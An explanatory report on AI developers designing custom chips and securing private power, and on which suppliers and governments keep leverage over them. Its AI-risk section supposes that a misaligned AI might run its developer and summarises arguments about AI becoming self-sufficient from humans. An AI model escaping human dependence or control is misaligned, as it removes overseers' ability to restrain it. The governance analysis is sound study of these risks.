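# Vertical integration of frontier AI developers into custom chips and private power

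## What it means for an AI developer to own its chips and power

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need hundreds of thousands of computer chips and as much electricity as a city. Most used to buy both. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI) increasingly design their own chips, secure dedicated gas and nuclear power, and control the data centers where the chips run. This is called vertical integration, which means that a company performs or owns a step of production that it used to buy from others.

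No developer has taken over every step of producing its chips and power. A company that designs its own chip still needs a factory to make it, and a company with its own power plant still needs fuel. So whether integration makes a developer harder to stop depends on which steps it controls and who controls the rest.

### From chip design to fuel

AI computing consists of training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 calculations, which companies spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. These chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A custom chip, or ASIC, is an accelerator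 that one company designs or commissions for its own workloads.

Chip design ends at tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. The factory usually belongs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that one foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC's own suppliers include the Dutch firm ASML, which sells the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light; Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, which sell silicon wafers; and Linde and Air Liquide, which sell purified gases. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than a thousand process steps in chipmaking and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

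A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates that step too, with a process it calls CoWoS, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Memory and packaging seem to have been the bottlenecks in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers.

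Server makers mount the packaged chips on boards and wire the boards into racks. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, so the building needs liquid cooling. Electricity comes from the public grid or from generators on the data center's side of its grid connection. Engineers call this second source behind-the-meter power. A site with no working grid connection is off-grid. Most of the new on-site plants burn natural gas, which arrives by pipeline.

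### Why data centers come in gigawatts

Chips differ so much between makers and generations that their number is a poor measure of a site's size. Electricity is a better measure because it limits how many chips of any kind the site can run. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* treats power as the most important number to know about one. A gigawatt is roughly the average consumption of Seattle. It could run somewhat fewer than 10,000 Nvidia racks that draw a little over 100 kilowatts each, or up to about 700,000 GPUs. Chip orders are now measured in gigawatts too. OpenAI (2025) announced "10 gigawatts" of custom accelerators with the chip company Broadcom. The record for the largest single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

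A project's gigawatt figure can refer to IT capacity, total facility power or nameplate capacity. IT capacity is the power available to a site's computers, excluding cooling and losses. Total facility power includes these and is 20 to 50 percent higher in Epoch AI's data. Nameplate capacity is the most that a power plant's generators could produce together, which is more than the plant can reliably deliver because some generators will be down for repair. The International Energy Agency calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a reliable on-site gas supply takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the demand it serves. At those ratios, one gigawatt of computers running on its own gas plant needs roughly 1.6 to 2.5 gigawatts of nameplate capacity, and a press release could accurately give either figure.

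### Four degrees of control

A developer can have more or less control over each of these inputs. It has the least control when it buys on the market, as developers do with Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter ended October 25, 2026. The buyer of a GPU gets a finished product but, without a further agreement, has no claim on the next batch, so Nvidia can raise the price or sell to someone else.

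A long contract reserves supply in advance. For electricity, this is usually a power purchase agreement, in which a customer commits to buy a plant's output for years without owning the plant. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that VoltaGrid, which installs gas engines at data centers, typically sells power this way. The customer has a legal claim on the electricity, while VoltaGrid procures, runs and maintains the engines.

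A developer can also design or own something that other companies make or run. For example, OpenAI designed its inference chip, Jalapeño, but Broadcom helped turn the design into silicon. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC manufactures the chip.

A developer has the most control over an input when it makes that input itself, but clear examples are hard to find. xAI comes close with the electricity it generated beside its Memphis data center, although Pandey and colleagues report that it rented the gas turbines. This kind of complication is typical because control over one input doesn't extend to the others, and a company that makes its own electricity may still get its generators from a supplier like any other customer.

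### Why companies integrate

The most obvious reason for a developer to own its chips is to save money. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, so producing what customers bought cost only about a quarter of what they paid. Little of that margin goes to TSMC, which manufactures the chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that Nvidia's earnings from 2025 alone could have paid for TSMC's entire capital spending over the previous three years. This may be why developers start with chip design, which carries a very large margin and requires no factory. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders that Amazon customers "want better price-performance" than Nvidia's chips give them. He also projects, according to GeekWire, that Amazon's own Trainium accelerator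 will at scale save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year". That forecast comes from the executive defending the spending, and Amazon will still pay other companies' margins on fabrication and memory.

Developers also make their own chips because computing capacity is scarce. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists the race for more capacity as a motive alongside lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia. A custom chip gives its owner a supply that Nvidia doesn't allocate. It does much less to relieve the shortages of memory and packaging, the scarcest parts in 2025, because a custom accelerator needs the same ones as a GPU. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last through at least the end of 2027.

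A company that trains models also knows which operations they perform most and can design a more efficient chip around those operations. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to move less data during inference and found in early testing that it performs "substantially better" per watt than the best existing chips (OpenAI, 2026). When electricity is the limiting factor at a site, performance per watt determines how much computing the owner gets from that site.

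AI developers build their own power supply mainly to start sooner. Pandey and colleagues found that data center developers request tens of gigawatts of grid connection each month in Texas alone, while approvals over a whole year totaled barely more than one gigawatt. Most types of new power plant also now take up to five years to go from requesting a connection to commercial operation. A gigawatt of AI computing can bring in $10 to $12 billion of revenue a year, so getting 200 megawatts running six months early is worth more than a billion dollars. On-site electricity usually costs more than grid electricity, and developers pay the difference to avoid the wait. Many plan to connect to the grid later and keep the generators as backup. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is reliably faster at large scale, because turbines have become scarce, and notes that most data center operators still prefer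 the grid.

Independence from governments is almost absent from these reasons. OpenAI didn't mention it in either of its chip announcements. The closest case is probably xAI's choice of a site on the border of two states, which improved its odds of getting an early permit from one of them, but the aim was speed. A company can weaken someone's hold over it without intending to, so the stated motives are weak evidence about the effect.

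### Why it matters for AI risk

Outside leverage is the ability of someone outside a project to change its conduct by withholding, or threatening to withhold, something it needs. Several proposals for restraining dangerous AI rely on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that chips provide this leverage because large clusters are easy to detect and count, sellers can keep hardware from a buyer in a way that nobody can keep an algorithm from one, and a handful of companies dominate several steps of production. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls that concentration "a governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring memory production, chip fabrication and the steps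 after them. The same dependence might constrain a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) if it came to run the company that built it, because it would still need parts, power and repairs from people outside.

Advocates of this leverage acknowledge most of its limits. Chips already delivered keep working. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs while running it takes only a few, so a supply cutoff hampers the next model far more than the current one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that better algorithms may reduce the computing that dangerous AI requires, and that countries could build their own chip industries. Barnett thinks governments could lose control in fifteen ways, none of which is a developer taking over its own supply chain. The closest is chip production spreading to more places, which doesn't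 happen when a developer has TSMC make its custom chips.

Others expect a leading project to outgrow its dependence. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks it plausible that within five to ten years an AI population could survive and grow without any humans, running the mines, chip factories and power plants itself. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this within twenty years below 10 percent. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an exchange with Cotra, Lee argues that robots take decades to become cheap and durable, and that chipmaking depends on know-how nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that know-how because it is profitable.

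A project might also outgrow everyone else economically while humans are still around. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers this possible for a country and unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", for a single company. In its example, a company with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and doubles them every month for nine months, passing the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. The essay originally judged doubling that fast unlikely soon after AI reaches human level, but a later note calls it more plausible. According to the essay, no country can make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of output, but a leader might accept that loss.

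These positions are partly compatible, since a lever can work today and fail in ten years. They differ on how long the dependence will last. Designing an accelerator or running a gas plant is a very small part of the self-sufficiency that Cotra describes, and doing either is not evidence that such self-sufficiency is near.

### Four questions for every layer

How much leverage remains is easier to judge one input at a time. The same questions apply to each:

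1. *Who could refuse?* Suppliers come first, but a landlord, a lender or a permitting office may also control something that the project cannot do without.
2. *How many substitutes exist?* A chokepoint is a step with so few providers that one refusal can stop or slow those who depend on it. ASML, alone in making EUV machines, is the clearest case. On-site gas looks very different at first: Pandey and colleagues counted twelve suppliers with more than 400 megawatts of American data center orders each. Yet Western production of turbine blades rests with four firms, so the count has to include the suppliers' suppliers.
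3. *How soon would a refusal be felt?* TSMC fabricates processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerators ship, by Epoch AI's estimate. If it stopped, a data center would notice months later, and its installed chips would keep running. If the electricity stopped, the computers would last only as long as the backup supply.
4. *Who could order the supplier to refuse?* Few companies turn away a large customer by choice, but a government may have the legal power to make them. That government need not be the developer's own. Turbine blades contain yttrium, a metal whose export the Chinese government controls.

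## How a custom AI chip is made, and which steps stay with outside suppliers

OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, is a well-documented example of an accelerator designed by an AI developer. OpenAI unveiled it in June 2026 and presented the first results in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip engineers. It is the first product of OpenAI's 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom. Broadcom aims to install racks of chips and network equipment between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. The two companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips. For the racks, OpenAI announced only a signed term sheet, which normally sets out a deal's main conditions before a full contract.

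SemiAnalysis's *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) puts the power draw of 128 Jalapeños and their host computers at roughly 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 10 gigawatts could run about 8 million Jalapeños. The actual number will differ because later generations will probably make up much of the total. OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 chips.

OpenAI needs other companies at nearly every step:

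| Step | OpenAI's part | Main outside supplier | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and logic | Core design | Broadcom, for connectivity | Other developers with chip teams |
| Design software | Uses it, adds its own AI tools | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Almost nobody at the leading edge |
| Physical implementation | Works alongside | Broadcom | Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip |
| Network switches | Plans the network | Broadcom | Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco |
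| Fabrication | None | TSMC | Samsung or Intel, after years of work |
| High-bandwidth memory | None | Probably Samsung | SK Hynix, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | None | TSMC | Intel and Amkor, at smaller scale |
| Boards and racks | Works alongside | Celestica | Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn and others |

### What OpenAI designs

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and the limit is how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It must read the model's weights from memory again for each token, so the limit is usually how fast the memory can deliver them.

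Jalapeño's specifications show how tight that limit is. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the chip has 216 gibibytes of HBM and can read 15.4 terabytes per second from it, so it could read its entire memory about 66 times a second. If a model filled that memory and used all its weights for every token, one chip could give a single user at most about 66 tokens a second, even with infinitely fast arithmetic. Operators get around this by spreading a model over many chips and by generating tokens for many users with each read. However, chips that share a model have to wait for data from one another.

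To reduce this waiting, OpenAI's architects divided the chip into slices and gave the processor cores in each slice their own nearby memory. That memory holds some of the weights and some of the KV cache (the stored results from earlier tokens that the model uses to generate the next one). A dedicated network carries the most common exchanges between slices. The drawback, as TechInsights points out, is that the hardware has to anticipate which data the cores will need, which is less predictable than having software schedule every transfer.

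They also decided against a common practice of running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. That practice is efficient when the balance between the two is stable, but OpenAI's traffic changes through the day and chips in the wrong group would sit idle, so every Jalapeño does both. This kind of decision draws on what OpenAI knows from serving its own models, which a supplier would know only secondhand.

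A developer gains the most control at the architecture step, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wants to build a design team too. But money and time don't guarantee a good result. SemiAnalysis contrasts Jalapeño with Meta's and Microsoft's programs, which in its judgment have yet to succeed despite starting much earlier.

### What Broadcom and the software vendors add

Engineers describe a chip's logic in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each clock tick. Other software checks that code, converts it into logic gates, and then places and wires billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of this software, and foundries certify it for each manufacturing process. OpenAI wrote part of the design in XLS, an open-source hardware language that produces RTL but doesn't replace the later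 tools.

Broadcom mainly handles physical implementation, which means turning the chip's logic into a layout that TSMC can manufacture and that will run at the intended speed and power. Chip designers usually reuse or license some circuit blocks that have worked in earlier chips, especially the interfaces that connect a processor to its memory and to other chips. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* notes that Broadcom reuses its own logic extensively across customers' designs, which lets it deliver new chips faster than its competitors.

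Broadcom also sells the network's switch chips. Each rack of 128 Jalapeños contains six of its Tomahawk 6 chips for traffic within the rack and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, four more for traffic to other racks. The chips let OpenAI join 16 racks, or 2,048 accelerators, into one system. Other companies make switches for Ethernet, which is an open standard, but to use them OpenAI would have to redesign the rack's wiring and probably requalify the whole system.

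Broadcom could delay Jalapeño in several ways, and OpenAI couldn't replace Broadcom in the middle of a generation. Between generations, OpenAI could move to a competitor such as Marvell or MediaTek, but it would have to replace any blocks that belong to Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told Axios that AI leaders "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU", though his sales pitch would have them rely on Broadcom instead. SemiAnalysis describes the financial effect of switching from Nvidia to Broadcom as trading Nvidia's high margins for Broadcom's lower, but still high, ones.

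### Nine months to tape-out

OpenAI took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, and believes that no advanced chip of this type has been developed faster. The figure depends on the starting point. In ServeTheHome's notes from the presentation, the nine months start at the first RTL code, after OpenAI had settled on an architectural concept in late 2024. SemiAnalysis counts from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 and gets about 16 months to the tape-out in November 2025. Designing such a chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware. Even on the longer count, OpenAI was roughly two to eight months faster than that, which is very fast for a team building its first chip.

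Engineers used OpenAI's own models to explore possible circuits and to shorten the cycle of changing the design, measuring the effect and verifying the result, so they could make major changes until the day they froze the RTL. AI-assisted design also made the unit that multiplies matrices 10 percent smaller than the human-designed version and the unit that handles lists of numbers 8 percent smaller, which left room for more computing on the same piece of silicon.

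It's hard to say how much of the speed came from AI. Broadcom's ready-made blocks also saved time, as did a skilled team with a large budget, and nobody has designed the same chip without AI for comparison. There is better evidence that AI helped with the software that runs on the chip. A new accelerator needs kernels, small programs that carry out each of a model's operations efficiently, and experts used to spend months writing them by hand. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that within two months, engineers using Codex, the company's coding agent, got three models that weren't in the original plan running well. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts.

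Much of the world's AI software uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the cost of rewriting it has kept customers from leaving. If AI can do the rewriting in weeks, that cost mostly disappears, which may matter more for Nvidia's leverage than the chip's circuits do. SemiAnalysis calls Nvidia's software advantage "potentially dead", but that seems premature on the basis of three models, none of them among the newest.

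AI could plausibly let developers do more of the design in-house. Broadcom does its layout work on computers, and software can check the results. AI has improved quickly at this kind of task. Licensed circuit blocks are harder to replace because buyers are paying partly for proof that the circuit has worked in real silicon, and a new block would need test chips from a foundry to provide that proof. A developer that wrote its own design software would still need TSMC's confidential data on its manufacturing process.

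However good design tools become, a chip still has to go through fabrication, memory supply, packaging and assembly. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects production to rise gradually over 2027, with most of the output near the end of that year. Design took nine months, while going from finished design to volume production would take about two years, so most of the wait would remain even if AI could design a chip overnight.

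### TSMC and ASML

TSMC makes Jalapeño's main processor die on a version of its 3-nanometer process. Lithography machines project the pattern for each layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers.

TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to print the finest layers. These machines make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and they can print at most 858 square millimeters in one exposure, which limits the size of a die. Tom's Hardware estimates from a photograph that Jalapeño's processor measures about 840 square millimeters. A designer who wants more silicon than one exposure allows has to join several dies, which increases the demand for advanced packaging.

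OpenAI doesn't need to deal with ASML directly, so any pressure from ASML would reach it through TSMC. The effect would also be slow, since a factory that doesn't get its next machine can keep using those it has, as long as ASML services them. In the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asks whether competitors might take more of the EUV machines that ASML plans to add for 2028. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, had already said that TSMC plans with its toolmakers well in advance and foresees no bottleneck. ASML also depends on TSMC's orders. TSMC doesn't intend to adopt ASML's newest type of machine, High-NA EUV, until 2030, when it expects the cost to suit mass production. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, an account of the October earnings call, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, rejecting the suggestion that the delay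 puts his company behind.

Samsung and Intel could in principle make a chip like Jalapeño, but a design for one company's process doesn't work on another's. On the July call, Wei estimated that a customer needs about five years to learn a foundry's technology, make test chips and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity. Wei has an interest in making this sound difficult, and a customer that accepts an older process or existing capacity could probably move sooner. OpenAI seems to be staying with TSMC. TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly to Deploy Custom AI Chip on TSMC N3 by End-2026* relays a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that OpenAI plans to make the second generation on A16, a more advanced TSMC process.

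TSMC is short of capacity, so it is adding 3-nanometer factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting older 5-nanometer equipment to the newer process. In October it announced another 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan, which should reach volume production in the first half of 2028. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Wei described the gap between demand and supply as still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their requests while TSMC builds.

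### Memory and packaging

Each Jalapeño has six stacks of HBM around its processor, so 8 million chips would need 48 million stacks, and only three companies could supply them. OpenAI chose HBM4, the newest generation, before Google's and Amazon's chip programs did. SemiAnalysis thinks Samsung is the likely supplier. HBM4 follows an industry standard, so OpenAI could also qualify SK Hynix or Micron, but it would compete for their output with Nvidia and AMD, which adopted HBM4 first.

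The memory makers are using their position to raise prices. Wei joked on the July call that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7 percent. Designing Jalapeño may have made OpenAI more dependent on the best memory, since the architecture gets its speed from using as much memory bandwidth as possible.

The dies and memory then go to advanced packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS process, they sit side by side on a thin layer that carries thousands of fine connections between them, and this assembly goes onto a larger base that connects to the circuit board. OpenAI's November 2025 tape-out covered the complete CoWoS design, so it committed the chip to TSMC's packaging as well as its wafers.

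Packaging was still scarce in mid-2026. Asked in July about EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, Wei said that capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Wei welcomed the competition because each chip that Intel packages lets TSMC sell another wafer. This is unusually good news for customers, since TSMC has the most control over packaging. But Intel's method is still unproven. In October Wei said that TSMC was already mass-producing packages five times the size of the largest single die, and doubted that anyone else could do the same.

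### What Arizona can make

TSMC's factories in Arizona could not have produced a finished Jalapeño in 2026, so they could not have protected its supply from a crisis around Taiwan. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first factory makes 4-nanometer chips, one generation older than Jalapeño's. The second factory will make 3-nanometer chips. By October TSMC had finished the building and was installing equipment, and volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than the company had planned. The third factory should receive its first equipment in September 2027, and TSMC is preparing the site for a fourth.

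Chips made in Arizona still go abroad before anyone can use them. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, found in early July that every Nvidia Blackwell die from Arizona went to Taiwan for packaging. Three weeks later TSMC had made some of the first dies there for Nvidia's newer GB300, and Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported that these were flown to Taiwan too. An American factory that depends on Taiwanese packaging offers little protection if Taiwan is cut off, because the wafers it makes would pile up unfinished.

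TSMC is working to close this gap. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Joseph Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). In July TSMC raised its planned investment in the state by $100 billion, to $265 billion, for wafer factories and packaging plants. Wei declined to give a firm schedule and said the pace would depend on the market.

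The pace of TSMC's American expansion also depends on Taiwan's government. Its Department of Investment Review had to approve the $20 billion that TSMC was sending to its American subsidiary for a wafer factory and a packaging plant (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). The department approved the transfer, but it could delay similar investments.

### Boards, racks and a few more suppliers

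Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, worked with OpenAI on the boards and racks. It is the easiest supplier to replace because Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn and several others build AI servers in large numbers. Switching would take OpenAI some months of engineering and testing.

The rack also depends on suppliers that get less attention. Jalapeño can't run a server alone, so each tray of eight accelerators connects to a host computer with two AMD processors and a large amount of ordinary memory. A full rack needs 32 AMD processors. Intel makes alternatives, but OpenAI couldn't easily avoid TSMC by changing processors. Wei says nearly all the companies that design processors for AI data centers are TSMC customers, whichever type of processor the data centers choose.

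### The results, and what Jalapeño doesn't do

At Hot Chips, OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open-weight models, using a public test that measures the whole process of serving a request:

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's output per watt at peak | Time to finish a request, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds |
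| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds |

SemiAnalysis, which runs the test, watched the measurements in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models answered as accurately as on Nvidia's chips. These comparisons didn't use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. When OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 with speculative decoding on the GB300 only, Jalapeño still produced about 1.5 times as much output per watt.

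Jalapeño's advantage is efficiency, but a single Nvidia GB300 still does more work. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts Nvidia's lead at 20 to 25 percent per chip package. The gap matters little at OpenAI's sites, where electricity is the limit, but it means OpenAI needs more packages for the same output while packaging is scarce.

Jalapeño should also be compared with Blackwell's successor, Rubin, which Nvidia had begun shipping by August, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of its chip. SemiAnalysis compared Jalapeño with the published Rubin results and found that it produces more output per megawatt and about the same per dollar, even though only Rubin was using speculative decoding. The test used single questions with fairly short prompts. Long sessions with AI agents put more strain on a system, and OpenAI hadn't published results for those.

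Jalapeño is also designed only for inference, not training. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* concludes that this leaves OpenAI highly dependent on Nvidia and others. OpenAI says it will keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely for both inference and training. TechInsights reports that their partnership may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, has said the company is considering its own training chips, but it has announced none.

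### Does a custom chip only exchange Nvidia for TSMC?

OpenAI depended on TSMC before it designed any chips, because TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs. Switching to a custom chip leaves that dependence unchanged, although skeptics argue that developers become dependent on TSMC by leaving Nvidia.

An Nvidia GPU reaches OpenAI only if Nvidia, TSMC and a memory maker all cooperate. For a Jalapeño, Broadcom takes Nvidia's place. OpenAI can therefore still get one kind of chip if either Nvidia or Broadcom refuses to supply it, but it gets neither kind if TSMC refuses or if the three memory makers refuse together. Having both kinds of chip removes Nvidia's power to ration a developer's inference computing and gives Broadcom power over only part of it.

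This is a real gain, because Nvidia was in a position to decide which AI companies grew fastest. It also helps before the chips arrive in large numbers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that keeping a credible choice of suppliers lets the company "maintain pricing discipline as market conditions change". TechInsights likewise sees Jalapeño more as bargaining power with Nvidia than as a replacement for it. But that bargaining power is limited by how many chips OpenAI can get elsewhere, which will be few until late 2027.

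Jalapeño frees OpenAI from Nvidia's allocation decisions but leaves it more exposed to TSMC's. When OpenAI buys GPUs, Nvidia has already secured the wafers and packaging, as one of TSMC's largest customers. For Jalapeño, OpenAI and Broadcom have to secure them, in competition with Nvidia. The Commercial Times report warned that Google, Nvidia and AMD had already reserved much of TSMC's capacity, and that OpenAI might not get enough to make its chip worthwhile. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes Wei as saying that TSMC doesn't "play favorites among our customers", but the company can't meet all the demand, so some rationing is unavoidable.

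Nvidia keeps most of its leverage in training. If it stopped selling to OpenAI, Jalapeños could still answer users' requests, but OpenAI would have to wait for other accelerators to train its next model. The chip helps with training only indirectly, by handling requests that would otherwise take up GPU time. An inference chip therefore has less effect than it first appears to have on efforts to slow the development of more capable models by restricting hardware.

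### Why suppliers rarely refuse

Suppliers could turn away a large AI customer, but in practice they almost never do, mainly because they want the revenue. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, and 68 percent of it, nearly $32 billion, came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. TSMC is also investing $60 to $64 billion in 2026 and plans 13 new factories in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere. To recover the cost of those factories, it needs AI companies to keep buying for years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, is concerned enough about this that the company checks on the construction of its customers' data centers, down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

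The same dependence restrains prices. When asked why TSMC doesn't charge more, Wei replied that customers couldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase and that TSMC wants them to succeed. Nvidia kept selling to OpenAI after OpenAI announced a competing chip, which is perhaps better evidence than anything a chief executive tells investors.

However, the revenue TSMC gets from AI companies protects them as a group much better than it protects any one of them. TSMC would lose most of its business if it refused them all, but during a shortage it could refuse one and lose very little, because others are waiting for the same wafers. The refused company might need years to move to another foundry. For now, each AI company therefore depends on TSMC more than TSMC depends on it, though the imbalance would shrink if supply caught up with demand.

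A supplier's leverage over OpenAI also depends on whether it could sell the product to someone else. HBM is a standard part that many other buyers are waiting for, so a memory maker risks almost nothing by demanding more from OpenAI, which fits the 86 percent margin. Broadcom has less leverage because OpenAI has no plans to let anyone else buy Jalapeño. If the two companies fell out, Broadcom could be left with chips and racks it couldn't sell, and OpenAI would lose its only source of them. TSMC is in between, because it can give an empty production slot to another customer but can't turn half-finished Jalapeño chips into GPUs.

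None of these incentives restrains a government, which could order TSMC or ASML to stop deliveries without giving up any sales of its own.

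## The chip programs of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic

OpenAI came late to custom chips. Google put its first TPU into production in 2016, and Amazon's chip group, Annapurna Labs, is on its third generation of Trainium. Both companies use these chips in very large numbers, so their programs are better evidence than Jalapeño of how much custom chips can reduce a developer's dependence on Nvidia. Both also supply chips to Anthropic, a rival developer that has none of its own.

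### Google's TPUs

Google relies on its own chips more than any other developer does. *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), reports that Google trained Gemini 3 and every earlier Gemini model entirely on TPUs.

In April 2026 Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs, the first to come as two different chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that either chip can do both jobs but each is more efficient at its own. Up to 9,600 of the training chips can work as one machine with two petabytes of shared HBM. The inference chip has 384 megabytes of fast memory on the processor, three times as much as the previous generation. Google chose that amount to fit the KV caches of reasoning models in everyday use, and it can measure those caches because it runs Gemini.

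Both new TPUs run alongside Google's own host processor, Axion, whereas Jalapeño relies on AMD's.

Several companies help Google turn its designs into chips. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* names Broadcom as the partner for the training chip and MediaTek for the inference chip, and reports that Google is negotiating with Marvell about further versions. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026), MediaTek supplied parts for the previous TPU at 20 to 30 percent below the cost of the alternatives. If Broadcom asked for too much, Google could give MediaTek more of the next generation. This gives Google a better bargaining position than OpenAI, which has only Broadcom.

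Having more partners doesn't help with the later steps, because they all send their designs to TSMC. The Next Web reports that MediaTek asked TSMC for seven times as much packaging capacity to fill Google's orders. It also gives projections of 4.3 million TPUs in 2026, 10 million in 2027 and more than 35 million in 2028. The last figure seems very optimistic, since it depends on capacity that TSMC has yet to build. The timing of the new chips is also uncertain, since Google planned to make both generally available by the end of 2026, but The Next Web puts the target at late 2027.

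Google still buys from Nvidia. It was among the first customers for the Vera Rubin system, partly because many of its cloud customers want to rent GPUs.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's current chip is Trainium3. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that the chip does more work per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in SemiAnalysis's public inference test, which OpenAI also used for Jalapeño. Trainium is also a training chip, and Anthropic trains Claude on it as well as on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training partner.

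On December 1, 2026, Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, which adds a second chip for the decode phase of inference. Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that this chip keeps its data in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the processor, so it avoids the delay of reading from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Amazon's new Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the extra chip.

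OpenAI rejected this kind of division for Jalapeño to avoid idle chips, but Amazon seems to have decided that the speed is worth that risk. A decode chip of this type also shifts some demand from memory makers to the foundry, because its SRAM is made on the same wafer as the processor.

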